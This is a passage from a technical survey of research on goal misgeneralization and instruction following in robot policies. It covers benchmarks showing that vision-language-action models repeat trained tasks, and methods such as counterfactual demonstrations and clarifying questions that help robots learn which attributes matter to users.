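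*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method for deciding when to ask for help performed best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. For controllers trained on the test conditions, including the raw observation helped in 15 of the 19 environments. The environments vary the starting states and the dynamics, so many of the failures may be ordinary losses of competence.

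More recent proposals use other signals, but these can also miss goal misgeneralization. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone only in states similar to ones it has already asked about. Whether a coin in mid-level counts as unfamiliar would depend on how the agent measures similarity. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a trusted mentor at random times and whenever its estimate of future reward falls too low. The random handovers could catch a misplaced coin, but an estimate like the CoinRun critic's would not trigger a handover as the agent headed for the wall.

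Another option is to train the policy to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) does this with 134 simulated episodes of a robot exploring tunnels, where a person could step in if the robot stopped making progress. A robot with the wrong goal keeps making progress toward the wrong place, so a lack of progress would not reveal the error. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded language-model agents for asking useful questions and found that the skill carried over between database queries and software engineering in both directions. Both tasks are text-based, however, and a missing detail in a written request may be much easier to detect than a coin that the policy has learned to ignore.

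## Does a policy follow a new goal when it is told of one?

The CoinRun agent received only the game screen, so nobody could tell it to pursue the coin. A goal-conditioned policy also receives a goal, so a user can give it a new one. Whether the policy pursues the new goal depends on how it learned to use that input.

### Positions outside the training data

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, tested whether policies trained *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, can reach positions that were never goals in training. In a simple example, a point moves around a plane, and most of the training goals lie on the upper half of a circle. The test goals lie all around that circle and another twice as large. For every goal, the best rule is to move straight towards it.

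Behaviour cloning learned this rule from clean expert recordings but copied the errors in noisy ones. A *pessimistic* method, which assigns a low value to actions that the recordings don't contain, stayed in the upper half when trained only on the clean recordings. Pessimism protects a policy from untested actions, but the policy may need those actions to reach an unseen goal. *Weighted imitation*, which copies recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight, did well with both kinds of data.

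Yang and colleagues also derived a bound on how much return a policy loses, compared with an expert, when the starting states and goals are new:

loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × (imitation error + expert gap + distribution shift + sampling error).

R is the largest possible reward. The policy copies a stand-in for the expert, made by reweighting the recordings. The imitation error is the difference between the policy and this stand-in, and the expert gap is that between the stand-in and a true expert. The distribution shift measures how much the combinations of state and goal differ between training and test. It ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means no overlap. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound assumes that the expert's rule still works for the new goals.

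The bound is useful for identifying what to improve, but it is too loose to predict how well a policy will do. With a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 5,000, but a policy can lose at most 50. If none of the test goals occurred in training, the distribution shift alone makes the bound 10,000.

Their method, GOAT, tries to reduce these terms by giving each recorded action a weight:

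w = u(s, g) × exp(βA(s, a, g)) × [1 if A(s, a, g) ≥ c, otherwise 0].

A is the action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better it is than what the policy would normally do. GOAT therefore favours good actions and discards the worst. The factor u is larger for rare combinations of state and goal. Yang and colleagues proved that if the test goals could be almost anything, spreading the training weight evenly over all combinations gives the smallest worst-case shift. Rarity is hard to measure directly, so GOAT trains several networks to predict the return and treats their disagreement as a sign that data is scarce. Reweighting can't help with combinations that never occur in the recordings, because they have no weight to increase.

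The benchmark has 26 simulated tasks in nine groups. Nine of the tasks use the same kinds of goals as the recordings, and the other 17 use unseen kinds. In one group, every recording shows an arm pushing a box around the right half of a table, and some of the tests have goals on the left.

The best version of GOAT succeeded 91.2% of the time on familiar goals and 70.9% on unseen ones. Behaviour cloning fell from 59.5% to 21.7%, and the pessimistic method from 68.7% to 46.5%. Most of GOAT's lead came from weighting by advantage, which favours good actions and raised success on unseen goals from 28.8% to 53.1%. Extra weight for rare combinations added 4.5 points. Some goals remained difficult, such as sliding an object to the far part of the table, where the best version succeeded 25.1% of the time.

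More recent evidence from a physical robot also suggests that coverage matters more than quantity. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, trained a robot arm to imitate 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or divided among four. When objects were in positions that neither set contained, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four.

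### New instructions in familiar scenes

New goal coordinates relate to the required movements in the same way as old ones, so a policy can extend a rule such as "move towards the goal" to them. Instructions in words don't have such a simple relation to movements. The vision-language-action models discussed here learned mostly by imitation, so they had to learn what each instruction meant from the demonstrations.

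Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF to test whether these models follow instructions. It keeps the scene layouts of the LIBERO tasks that the models had trained on, but asks for something else that is possible in the same scene. The "CF" stands for "counterfactual". There are 50 tasks in four suites:

- *CF-Spatial* (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
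- *CF-Object* (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- *CF-Long* (10 tasks) gives longer instructions that involve new targets.
- *CF-OOD* (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared during fine-tuning on LIBERO.

Fang and colleagues give each model two scores. The *faithful* score is the share of trials in which the robot does what the instruction asks, and the *biased* score is the share in which it does the scene's original training task instead. They calculate both scores for completing the task and for merely touching the right object, which they call *grounding*. Grounding helps distinguish a robot that went for the wrong object from one that chose the right object but dropped it.

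The table gives averages over the four suites, with 50 trials per task. The last column comes from the standard LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task | Standard tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |
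| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% | – |

With their normal instructions, the first three models succeed on 94% to 97% of the standard tasks. They can move objects around these scenes, but when told to do a new task, they keep doing the one they practised. But on CF-Long, X-VLA completed the new task 47.6% of the time and the old one only 9.1%.

### Why the old task wins

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to a *vision shortcut*. In most LIBERO scenes, the demonstrations cover only one task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. As with the coin at the end of the level, nothing in training requires the model to distinguish the requested task from the usual one. The exception is LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. Without an instruction, none of the three models succeeded there more than about 10% of the time.

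To test the explanation, they removed the original task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The models could do many of the new tasks, but the familiar object had diverted them. With that object removed, they still failed in 60% of trials.

The results for π0 fit this explanation less well. Without an instruction, it completed only 15.6% of LIBERO's long tasks. On CF-Long, where it had a new instruction, it completed the old task 63.1% of the time. If the scene alone triggered the old behaviour, π0 should have completed more of the long tasks without an instruction. The blank instruction may have disrupted the model because it is unusual, or the new instruction may have helped to trigger the old task.

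Chen and colleagues found evidence for this second possibility. They changed instructions or scenes and compared 381 attempts by π0.5 with the tasks it had learned. In 52% of the attempts the robot repeated the original task, and in 15% it did another task from its training data. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly did. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot did another familiar task in 44 of 120 attempts. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share the same scene, so the scene can't explain which one the robot did.

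In nine trials, researchers put a different object in the usual place of the one named in the instruction, then shifted it by 10 cm. Every time, the robot reached for the wrong object and corrected for the shift. It used its camera to guide the movement, but not to check which object it was reaching for. The researchers conclude that the model uses an instruction to look up a familiar movement, which it then adjusts to what the camera shows.

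To test whether the model's internal state determined this choice, they replaced that state during an attempt with the one produced by another task's scene and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also removed current visual information.

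The two explanations are compatible. If a scene always comes with one task, the picture and the instruction both identify that task, and a model can rely on either. If several tasks share a scene, the model needs the instruction to tell them apart, but it can still succeed in training by memorising a movement for each instruction.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *counterfactual action guidance*, which needs no change to the trained model. At each decision, the program computes the action aₗ that the model would take with the instruction and the action a₀ that a policy would take from the image alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

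a = a₀ + ω(aₗ − a₀).

With ω = 1, this is the model's usual action. Suppose that, without an instruction, the gripper would move 4 cm to the right, towards the familiar object. An instruction to fetch something on the left reduces this to 1 cm, which is still the wrong way. With ω = 1.5, the movement is 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, or half a centimetre to the left. With ω = 3, it is 5 cm to the left. Larger values overcome a stronger tendency to move towards the familiar object but make the movements less accurate. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most on the scene.

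The image-only action can come from the same model with a blank instruction or from a separate model trained without instructions. With a separate model, π0.5's average success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and its success on the old ones fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Guidance therefore stopped the policy from doing the old task much more often than it got the policy to do the new one. Gains on the new tasks were smaller for OpenVLA-OFT (from 0.4% to 2.1%) and π0 (from 9.6% to 10.4%).

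In tests on a physical arm, π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. Guidance raised average success by 17.2 points. In a scene with three identical cups, the 20 demonstrations showed the robot taking the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, it went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and still did so in 12 with guidance.

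Guidance can't make a robot perform a skill it hasn't learned. When the robot had seen no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, it failed all ten trials, with or without guidance. After two demonstrations it succeeded in eight of ten, and guidance did not improve on that.

The remedy can also backfire. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried a closely related technique on a version of π0.5 that had learned many tasks in each scene. On familiar instructions and layouts, its score for choosing the right behaviour fell from 93.6% to 43.6% at a setting of 1.5. They suggest that a blank instruction gave this model no clear default task, so the difference between the two actions was mostly noise. The remedy seems to work only when the policy has a strong default behaviour to counteract.

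### Making the instruction matter in training

Another approach is to change the training data so that a model can't succeed without using the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as increasing I(a; ℓ | o), the information that the instruction ℓ gives about the action a once the observation o is known. If this quantity is zero, a model that ignores instructions can fit the training data as well as one that uses them.

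One method adds alternative instructions and actions to existing recordings. Suppose a recording shows a robot putting corn in a pot, and there is also a plate on the table. A vision-language model looks at the image and proposes another instruction, such as "put the corn on the plate". A second model turns this into a simple command, "move the corn to the plate", and a policy trained on such commands generates the movement. The training data then contains the same image with two instructions that call for different actions.

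The method used 60,000 recordings to produce 500,000 alternative instructions with matching actions. The labels weren't very accurate. Human judges rated about 70% of the alternatives correct in a sample from a similar navigation dataset.

Glossop and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the added data on six tasks with a physical arm. The two did about equally well when only one task was possible, but with distractors on the table, the policy trained on the added data succeeded about twice as often. The standard policy often wavered between plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth. The distractors made the instruction necessary because the scene no longer showed which task the user wanted, whereas in earlier tests they were just objects for the robot to ignore.

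CAST keeps the scene and changes the instruction. Chen and colleagues instead added mirrored or shifted scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements, and trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. This raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when objects swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the task changed.

The improvement depended closely on what the new data varied. When the instruction named a new destination, the original model still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the retrained model did so in 3. But when the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. The added scenes varied the destinations' positions, but every instruction in that suite mentioned a bowl.

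#### Learning from mismatched instructions

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses mismatches between instructions and actions to learn a reward, then trains the policy by offline reinforcement learning. Pairing a demonstration of one instruction with a different instruction gives an example of what not to do, which ordinary imitation never provides.

They train two classifiers. D₁ estimates whether an action came from an expert or from the policy, and D₂ estimates whether it matches the instruction. The reward combines them:

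r = (1 − w) log D₁ + w log D₂,

where w sets their relative importance. The alternative instructions must be similar enough to the original to make the distinction useful, but not so similar that the same action would be right for both. When the method replaces both the instruction and the action, the new pair might happen to match, so it treats such pairs as unlabelled instead of wrong. The policy still learns only from expert actions, but the learned reward determines how much weight each one gets.

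The tests used LIBERO-PRO, which separates changes to the task from changes to appearance, position and wording. Averaged over its four suites, success on changed tasks was 25% for π0.5 trained by imitation, 31% with offline reinforcement learning but no mismatched examples, and 41% with the full CounterAlign method. For changed positions, the averages were 27%, 38% and 41%. The mismatched examples helped mainly with new tasks, while most of the improvement on new positions came from reinforcement learning. CounterAlign also did better than π0.5 on all four tasks with a physical robot, but those trials varied the objects' positions, not the requested task.

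Chen and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO's released code scored policies on the changed task but gave them the old instruction, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. They corrected this in their own tests, where π0.5 averaged 26% on changed tasks. Kondoh and colleagues' score of 25% for the same model is so close that their policies probably received the new instructions too.

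### Do newer models still fail?

In tests published in September 2026, Chen and colleagues still found the problem in the current models GR00T-N1.7 and π0.5. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded on 51.4% of changed tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite, but on only about 10% in each of the other three suites.

Guo and colleagues tested nine models after training them in scenes where they needed the instruction to identify the task. Their benchmark, RoboFollow, has 75 training tasks but only six types of starting scene. They measure 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. This is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks instead of about two.

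The benchmark scores whether the robot attempts the right behaviour separately from whether it carries it out. The table averages π0.5's scores for attempting the right behaviour over the benchmark's four groups of scenes.

| Test | Right behaviour attempted |
|---|---|
| Familiar layout and instruction | 92% |
| Objects swapped, familiar instruction | 56% |
| Familiar layout, new combination of familiar terms | 39% |
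| Both changed | 36% |
| Familiar layout, no instruction | 15% |

The last row shows that the model had learned to depend on instructions. It still chose badly when familiar terms appeared in new combinations, so removing the vision shortcut didn't fix that problem. This fits the idea that the model looks up a movement for each instruction it has learned. The other eight models also did worse when layouts or instructions changed.

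Better language understanding didn't solve the problem either. One policy used a vision-language model that had got 19 of 20 questions right about the objects in one group of scenes. With familiar layouts and new combinations of terms, the policy attempted the right behaviour only 31% of the time. More varied training may help more. Guo and colleagues didn't include π0.7, a newer model, among the nine they tested, but they note that its developers report stronger instruction following with more diverse data.

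If a robot goes wrong, the user might try to correct it with further instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* by rerunning 390 failed attempts by three general-purpose models, with the goal unchanged. Retries with a different random seed succeeded 28% of the time. Retries with the original seed and a correction explaining what to do differently succeeded 13% of the time, or 12% when the correction was the opposite of what it should have been. The similar results for right and wrong corrections suggest that the models made little use of the content of the corrections.

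Park and colleagues then retrained models on the same demonstrations, with descriptions of each stage of the movement instead of one instruction for the whole task. The robots' movements matched the direction given in a correction in about 84% of episodes, up from 53% (chance would give 50%). Task success didn't consistently improve.

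## How can a robot find out whether a changed attribute matters to its user?

A user who asks a robot for "my mug" hasn't said whether the mug's material matters. If the mug is glass and the robot has only handled ceramic and metal ones, it needs to know whether the difference matters to the user, and it can't learn that from its training data.

### Why training data cannot settle it

Suppose every training scene contained a single ball, which was red and striped. The test scene has a plain red ball on the left and a striped blue ball on the right. One user wants a red ball and another wants a striped one. In training, touching the ball would have satisfied either user, so the rewards and demonstrations would have been the same for both.

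The same argument works for any two rewards that agree on every training state but demand mutually exclusive actions in one test scene:

1. Both rewards produce the same training data, so the policy is the same whichever reward the user has in mind. Let p be the probability that it does what the first reward demands, and q the probability that it does what the second demands.
2. It can't do both, so p + q ≤ 1, and its average success over the two rewards, (p + q)/2, is at most 50%.

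Neither a larger network nor more data from the same scenes raises this limit. Knowing what people usually want can help, because the 50% figure gives both rewards equal weight. If nine users in ten want a red ball, a policy that always goes to the red one succeeds 90% of the time, but it always fails the tenth user.

The problem comes from states that training left out, such as a scene with a striped blue ball. A new starting position alone doesn't cause it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if a learned reward has the right optimal policies throughout an environment, it keeps them wherever the agent starts.

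Watching the user for longer in the same task doesn't help either. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that infinitely many rewards are consistent with what a person does in any single task. But *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner can remove this kind of ambiguity by watching someone act in a small number of well-chosen environments. In the ball example, the robot needs only one such environment, where the user chooses between a plain red ball and a striped blue one.

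A household robot can edit a picture of the kitchen and ask the user about it, since it can't rebuild the kitchen to run such a test.

### Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation

Peng and colleagues built their method, Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation, around this idea. The program has a list of the objects in the scene and their attributes, and an image editor that can change any of them. It treats the policy as a black box. The method has six steps:

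1. The robot attempts the task in the new scene, and the user reports that it failed.
2. The user demonstrates the task once in that scene.
3. The program searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would make the policy act as the user did.
4. It shows the user the failed attempt alongside the policy's successful run in the edited scene, called a *counterfactual demonstration*, and asks whether the edited attribute should matter.
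5. If the user says no, the program adds copies of the demonstration that vary only that attribute.
6. It fine-tunes the policy on the demonstration and any copies. If the robot still fails, the process starts again.

Let s be the test scene, s̃ an edited version, and Φᵢⱼ(s) the value of attribute j of object i. The search in step 3 solves

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φᵢⱼ(s̃) ≠ Φᵢⱼ(s)], subject to |ãₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t.

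The sum counts the attributes that differ between the two scenes. The constraint requires the policy's action in the edited scene, ãₜ, to be within a small tolerance ε of the user's action, hₜ, throughout the run.

In the paper's example, a factory has trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs. At home, the user asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The user might blame the table or the mug's position. The user then demonstrates the task by fetching the mug, and the program tries its edits. Suppose removing the table or recolouring the mug leaves the policy's movements far from the demonstration, but changing glass to ceramic makes them match. That one edit is enough, so the program asks the user about the mug's material.

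If the user says that any mug will do, the program makes copies of the demonstration with the mug in each known material. If the material matters, perhaps because the user thinks of the glass object as a cup rather than a mug, the program makes no copies.

The search finds an attribute that affects the policy, but the robot still has to ask whether that attribute matters to the user. It can't learn this from the demonstration, because with only a glass mug on the table, a user who cares about the attribute and one who doesn't would make the same movements.

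A user who tells the robot that an attribute doesn't matter can save many demonstrations. VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colours, so a user who cares about neither the shape nor the colour of one object turns a single demonstration into 2,349. In The Robot Report, Peng described the aim as demonstrating with one mug instead of 30,000.

### The user study

Before the main study, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot in VIMA to see whether people could identify relevant attributes without counterfactuals. They asked five people which attributes were relevant to each of five tasks, and none did better than chance.

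Two of them listed too many attributes. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they included the colours of both objects because they weren't sure what might affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the pan's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal might be something other than a pan.

The main study had 20 participants, two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each did 12 tasks across VIMA and the two simpler environments, which gave 240 responses. Participants saw the robot fail and had to identify which change caused the failure, then judge whether that change should matter for the task. In the baseline condition they saw only the failure, and in the experimental condition they also saw a counterfactual demonstration.

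Participants identified the cause significantly more often with counterfactuals in all three environments (p < 0.001 in each). The effect was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most attributes. This result concerns how well participants understood the policy, and it is consistent with the pilot.

When the changed attribute mattered, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. For example, someone whose task was "go to the blue object" had to reject a run with a red object. When a participant wrongly accepted a counterfactual, the method would have trained the robot to ignore an attribute it needed.

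The 79% means little on its own, since a participant who rejected every counterfactual would score 100%. But participants answered significantly differently when the attribute didn't matter, so they weren't rejecting everything. Let a be the share of correct answers when the attribute doesn't matter. If the attribute matters half the time, a robot that follows participants' answers decides correctly (79% + a)/2 of the time, which beats the 50% ceiling as long as a is above 21%.

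### How far the results go

Peng and colleagues assigned a reward to each task and told participants what it was, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The 79% therefore mostly shows that people can apply a written request to a picture. Peng and colleagues interpret it as confirming that people have preferences that a task description may leave out, but here the description included the preference. A robot that understood the request could have worked out the answer without asking. The study would have been more informative if participants had used their own mugs and given their own preferences about them.

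It's also unclear whether each participant answered once or twice. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, which would mean that each person took part in only one condition, but they describe showing participants the failure, then the counterfactual, and then repeating the questions. The total of 240 fits one response per person per task, since two would make 480 unless each pair was counted as one. If everyone answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same task again.

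The fine-tuning experiments simulated participants' feedback instead of using their answers directly. In each environment, a program chose the correct attribute as often as participants had and otherwise chose at random. The demonstrations came from an ideal demonstrator, not a participant. The experiments show that varying the correct attribute made fine-tuning more efficient. More accurate feedback also made it more efficient, but that was almost guaranteed given the first result.

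Peng and colleagues evaluated fine-tuning only on shifts that didn't matter to the assigned reward. This is a serious gap because the method helps little when the user says an attribute does matter. The program then has one demonstration of going to the yellow goal and no example of passing up a red one. The user's answer stops the program from training the policy to ignore colour, but the policy may already ignore it.

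The search also depends on the editor and the list of attributes, and it can't find a cause of failure that isn't on the list. Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively, but the list can be too long for that. With two objects in a VIMA scene, there are 216 ways to change one shape or colour and more than 16,000 ways to change two, and the program has to run the policy for each. Peng and colleagues suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first. They also acknowledge that a user may have a more complicated rule, such as accepting blue and green but not red, which a yes-or-no question about colour can't capture.

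Some relevant attributes may not have names. For image classifiers, *Model Diagnosis and Correction via Linguistic and Implicit Attribute Editing* also edits attributes that language can't describe accurately. A robot could show its user such an edit, but asking whether the attribute should matter would be harder.

Counterfactuals remain uncommon in this field. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes their use in reinforcement learning as limited to grid worlds and Atari games, but there is at least one test on a physical machine. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025), researchers generated laser scans that would change a wheeled robot's action, then recreated the scenes with real obstacles. One counterfactual made the robot drive forward by adding obstacles in front of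 it. Few users would guess that from watching the robot, which may help explain why the pilot participants did so badly.

### Wrong goal or poor skill?

The method grew out of a broader question about why agents fail. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared where people and trained agents looked in Atari game states in which the agents made mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's attention in those states was less like a person's than usual, which suggests that the agent missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, it was more like a person's than usual, so the agent had probably attended to the right things but still made a bad decision.

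Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022) applied a similar distinction to goal-conditioned policies in a workshop paper, *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*. A policy may fail because it has inferred the wrong goal (a "what" failure) or because it can't reach the right one (a "how" failure). They trained a policy to produce a mask over the image showing which parts it used to represent the task. If the user wanted the mug, a mask over a bowl meant a "what" failure, while a mask over the mug meant a "how" failure if the arm still missed. Participants who saw the mask identified the type of failure significantly better than those who saw only the robot's actions.

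In master's-level research that led to the 2023 method, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023) kept the two types of failure but used Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation to identify the cause. A mask shows what the policy attends to, whereas a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the policy to succeed, which makes it easier to choose new training data.

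The robot in *EDITH* (2026) infers what a person wants from their gaze and a head-mounted camera. To compare how many failures came from wrong inferences and how many from poor execution, *EDITH* had a human take over the inference and left the movements to the robot. On average, wrong inferences caused more failures, although the balance varied between tasks. Most of the wrong inferences involved picking a slightly wrong moment in the video, not misjudging which attributes mattered.

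### Working out relevance from the request

Often the request or common sense is enough to tell whether an attribute matters. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify what matters before training the policy. Their method lists the objects and colours in a scene and uses GPT-4 to classify each one as relevant or irrelevant to the request. An image editor then turns the scene into a mask with ones where the relevant objects are and zeros everywhere else. The policy, which learns by imitation, receives this mask but not the text of the request.

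For "bring me a fruit", the mask includes both an orange and an apple, and the policy can treat them alike. For "bring me the red mug", the mask leaves out a blue mug. The same change of colour can therefore alter the policy's input for one request but not for another. None of the fixed methods for ignoring distractors can adapt to the request in this way.

In VIMA, the masks were similar to hand-designed ones and took a fraction of the time to make. They also made the policies more robust to unfamiliar scenes and ambiguous requests. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines, and three of the researchers decided which objects counted as correct for a request such as "something that holds water". The language model's choices therefore had to match the researchers' common sense, and the 50% argument could still fail for a user with unusual wishes. One version of the method lets a person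 correct the list of relevant features before training.

#### Preferences that the request leaves out

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses preferences that users don't state. In its example, a cautious user throws away a can in two scenes but behaves differently when electronics are nearby. The instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference, so the user must care about something else.

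The program looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the movements differ substantially but the language-guided description of the scene is the same. It gives the language model both scenes and asks what preference could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics. The model proposes several explanations with probabilities, and the program measures how uncertain it is using the entropy,

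H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Three explanations with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.57 bits, while three equally likely explanations have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the program accepts the most likely explanation. If it is above the threshold, the program asks the user. The program is likely to ask about "pick up my favourite object", because it can't infer a stranger's favourite from common sense.

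This approach uses behaviour in more than one scene, as the theory recommends, but it needs a pair of scenes between which the hidden preference changes what the user does. If the user never demonstrates near a laptop, for example, the robot has no difference in behaviour from which to infer a preference about laptops.

*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to help learn the reward. For each demonstration and instruction, GPT-4o marks which parts of the state matter, and training penalises the reward model for responding to the others. When the instruction is ambiguous, GPT-4o also uses the demonstration to clarify it. As with the other methods, the language model can be wrong. If it failed to mark something the user cares about, training would push the reward model to ignore it.

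### Asking before acting

All of these methods need demonstrations, and *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* also needs the robot to fail. A robot can sometimes avoid failing by asking the user first. In *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), a user says "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs on the table, and the robot asks questions until it knows which one to pick up.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a robot that asks the question that should narrow down the candidates most. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean any of four mugs. Two are red and two are blue, while one is large and three are small. Asking about colour always halves the candidates, which gains 1 bit of information. Asking about size gains only 0.81 bits on average, so the robot asks about colour. If two questions are equally informative, it asks the one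 that people find easier to answer.

The answer "blue" identifies today's mug but doesn't show whether the colour matters. The user may have mentioned it only because the robot asked. If the robot finds a green mug tomorrow, it won't know whether that mug is acceptable unless it also asked whether any mug would do.

A model also has to recognise that it should ask. In experiments without physical robots, *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless something prompts them to seek clarification. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one remedy, AskToAct, which trains a model on deliberately incomplete requests so that it learns to ask for the missing details.

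#### Ask the user or retrain the policy?

Asking the user a question doesn't help if the robot understands the request but can't carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that distinguishes this case from one where the robot is unsure what the user wants. The policy proposes several movements, and a world model predicts their outcomes. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words and estimates how likely it is to be what the user asked for. It can also choose "none of the above".

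These estimates are often overconfident, so the system corrects for this with *conformal prediction*. It uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff so that the options above it include the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. Suppose the task is to put a block in a hole and the cutoff is 0.2. If the model gives the left hole 0.5, the right hole 0.4 and "none" 0.1, both holes are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the user meant. If only one movement is above the cutoff, the robot carries it out. If only "none" is, the robot asks a person to help retrain the policy.

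Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that didn't calibrate the model. The earlier system KnowNo also used conformal prediction to decide when to ask, but it assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose.

The guarantee requires calibration examples from the same distribution as the test scenes. In an unfamiliar kitchen, those examples may no longer be representative. A glass mug could cause the model to assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so the robot wouldn't ask the user.

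### Attributes that the user neglected to demonstrate

A user may care about something without showing it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

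Their model makes the ambiguity explicit. The probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention to it, and the robot cannot tell which from more demonstrations like these.

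The program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To judge how much is a lot, it compares the demonstrations with simulated trajectories from policies that either pursue or ignore each feature. A language model removes features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When the program learns the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more weight for the named feature and the original demonstrations more weight for the other features.

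In simulation, with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a physical robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when participants first watched the robot try the task. Watching the robot was therefore no more useful than no guidance, much as in the pilot for Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation.

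The gains are small, and they combine the effects of the explanation and the extra weighting, because the main comparison used that weighting only when the robot had named a feature. The researchers also ensured that the robot always named the right feature, and they told participants in advance what to care about. The study therefore tests whether a specific request produces better demonstrations, not whether the robot can discover a person's own wishes.

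The method would also have trouble with an attribute that never changed in training. If the bowl was white in every demonstration, the program would infer that the user cared about its colour. If the simulated comparisons also contained only white bowls, they would provide no evidence about whether colour matters. In both cases, the variation in the data would give the robot no reason to ask about colour before it encountered a blue bowl.

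## Which shifts can a policy adapt to without feedback about the new reward?

A user who answers a robot's questions about mugs reveals part of the intended reward. Many adaptation methods don't use such answers and instead update the policy from what the robot can record or compute itself, which limits what they can learn.

In the earlier scene, a blue ball is nearby and a red ball is farther away. One user accepts any ball, and another wants only red. If the robot records only camera images, its own actions and their physical effects, it collects the same data for both users. Any update rule based on that data produces the same policy for both, so it serves at least one of them poorly.

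An adaptation method can detect a changed reward only if it receives information at test time that depends on what the user wants, such as a demonstration or a reward signal. It cannot detect the change from the way a ball rolls.

### Raising the predictions of a frozen critic

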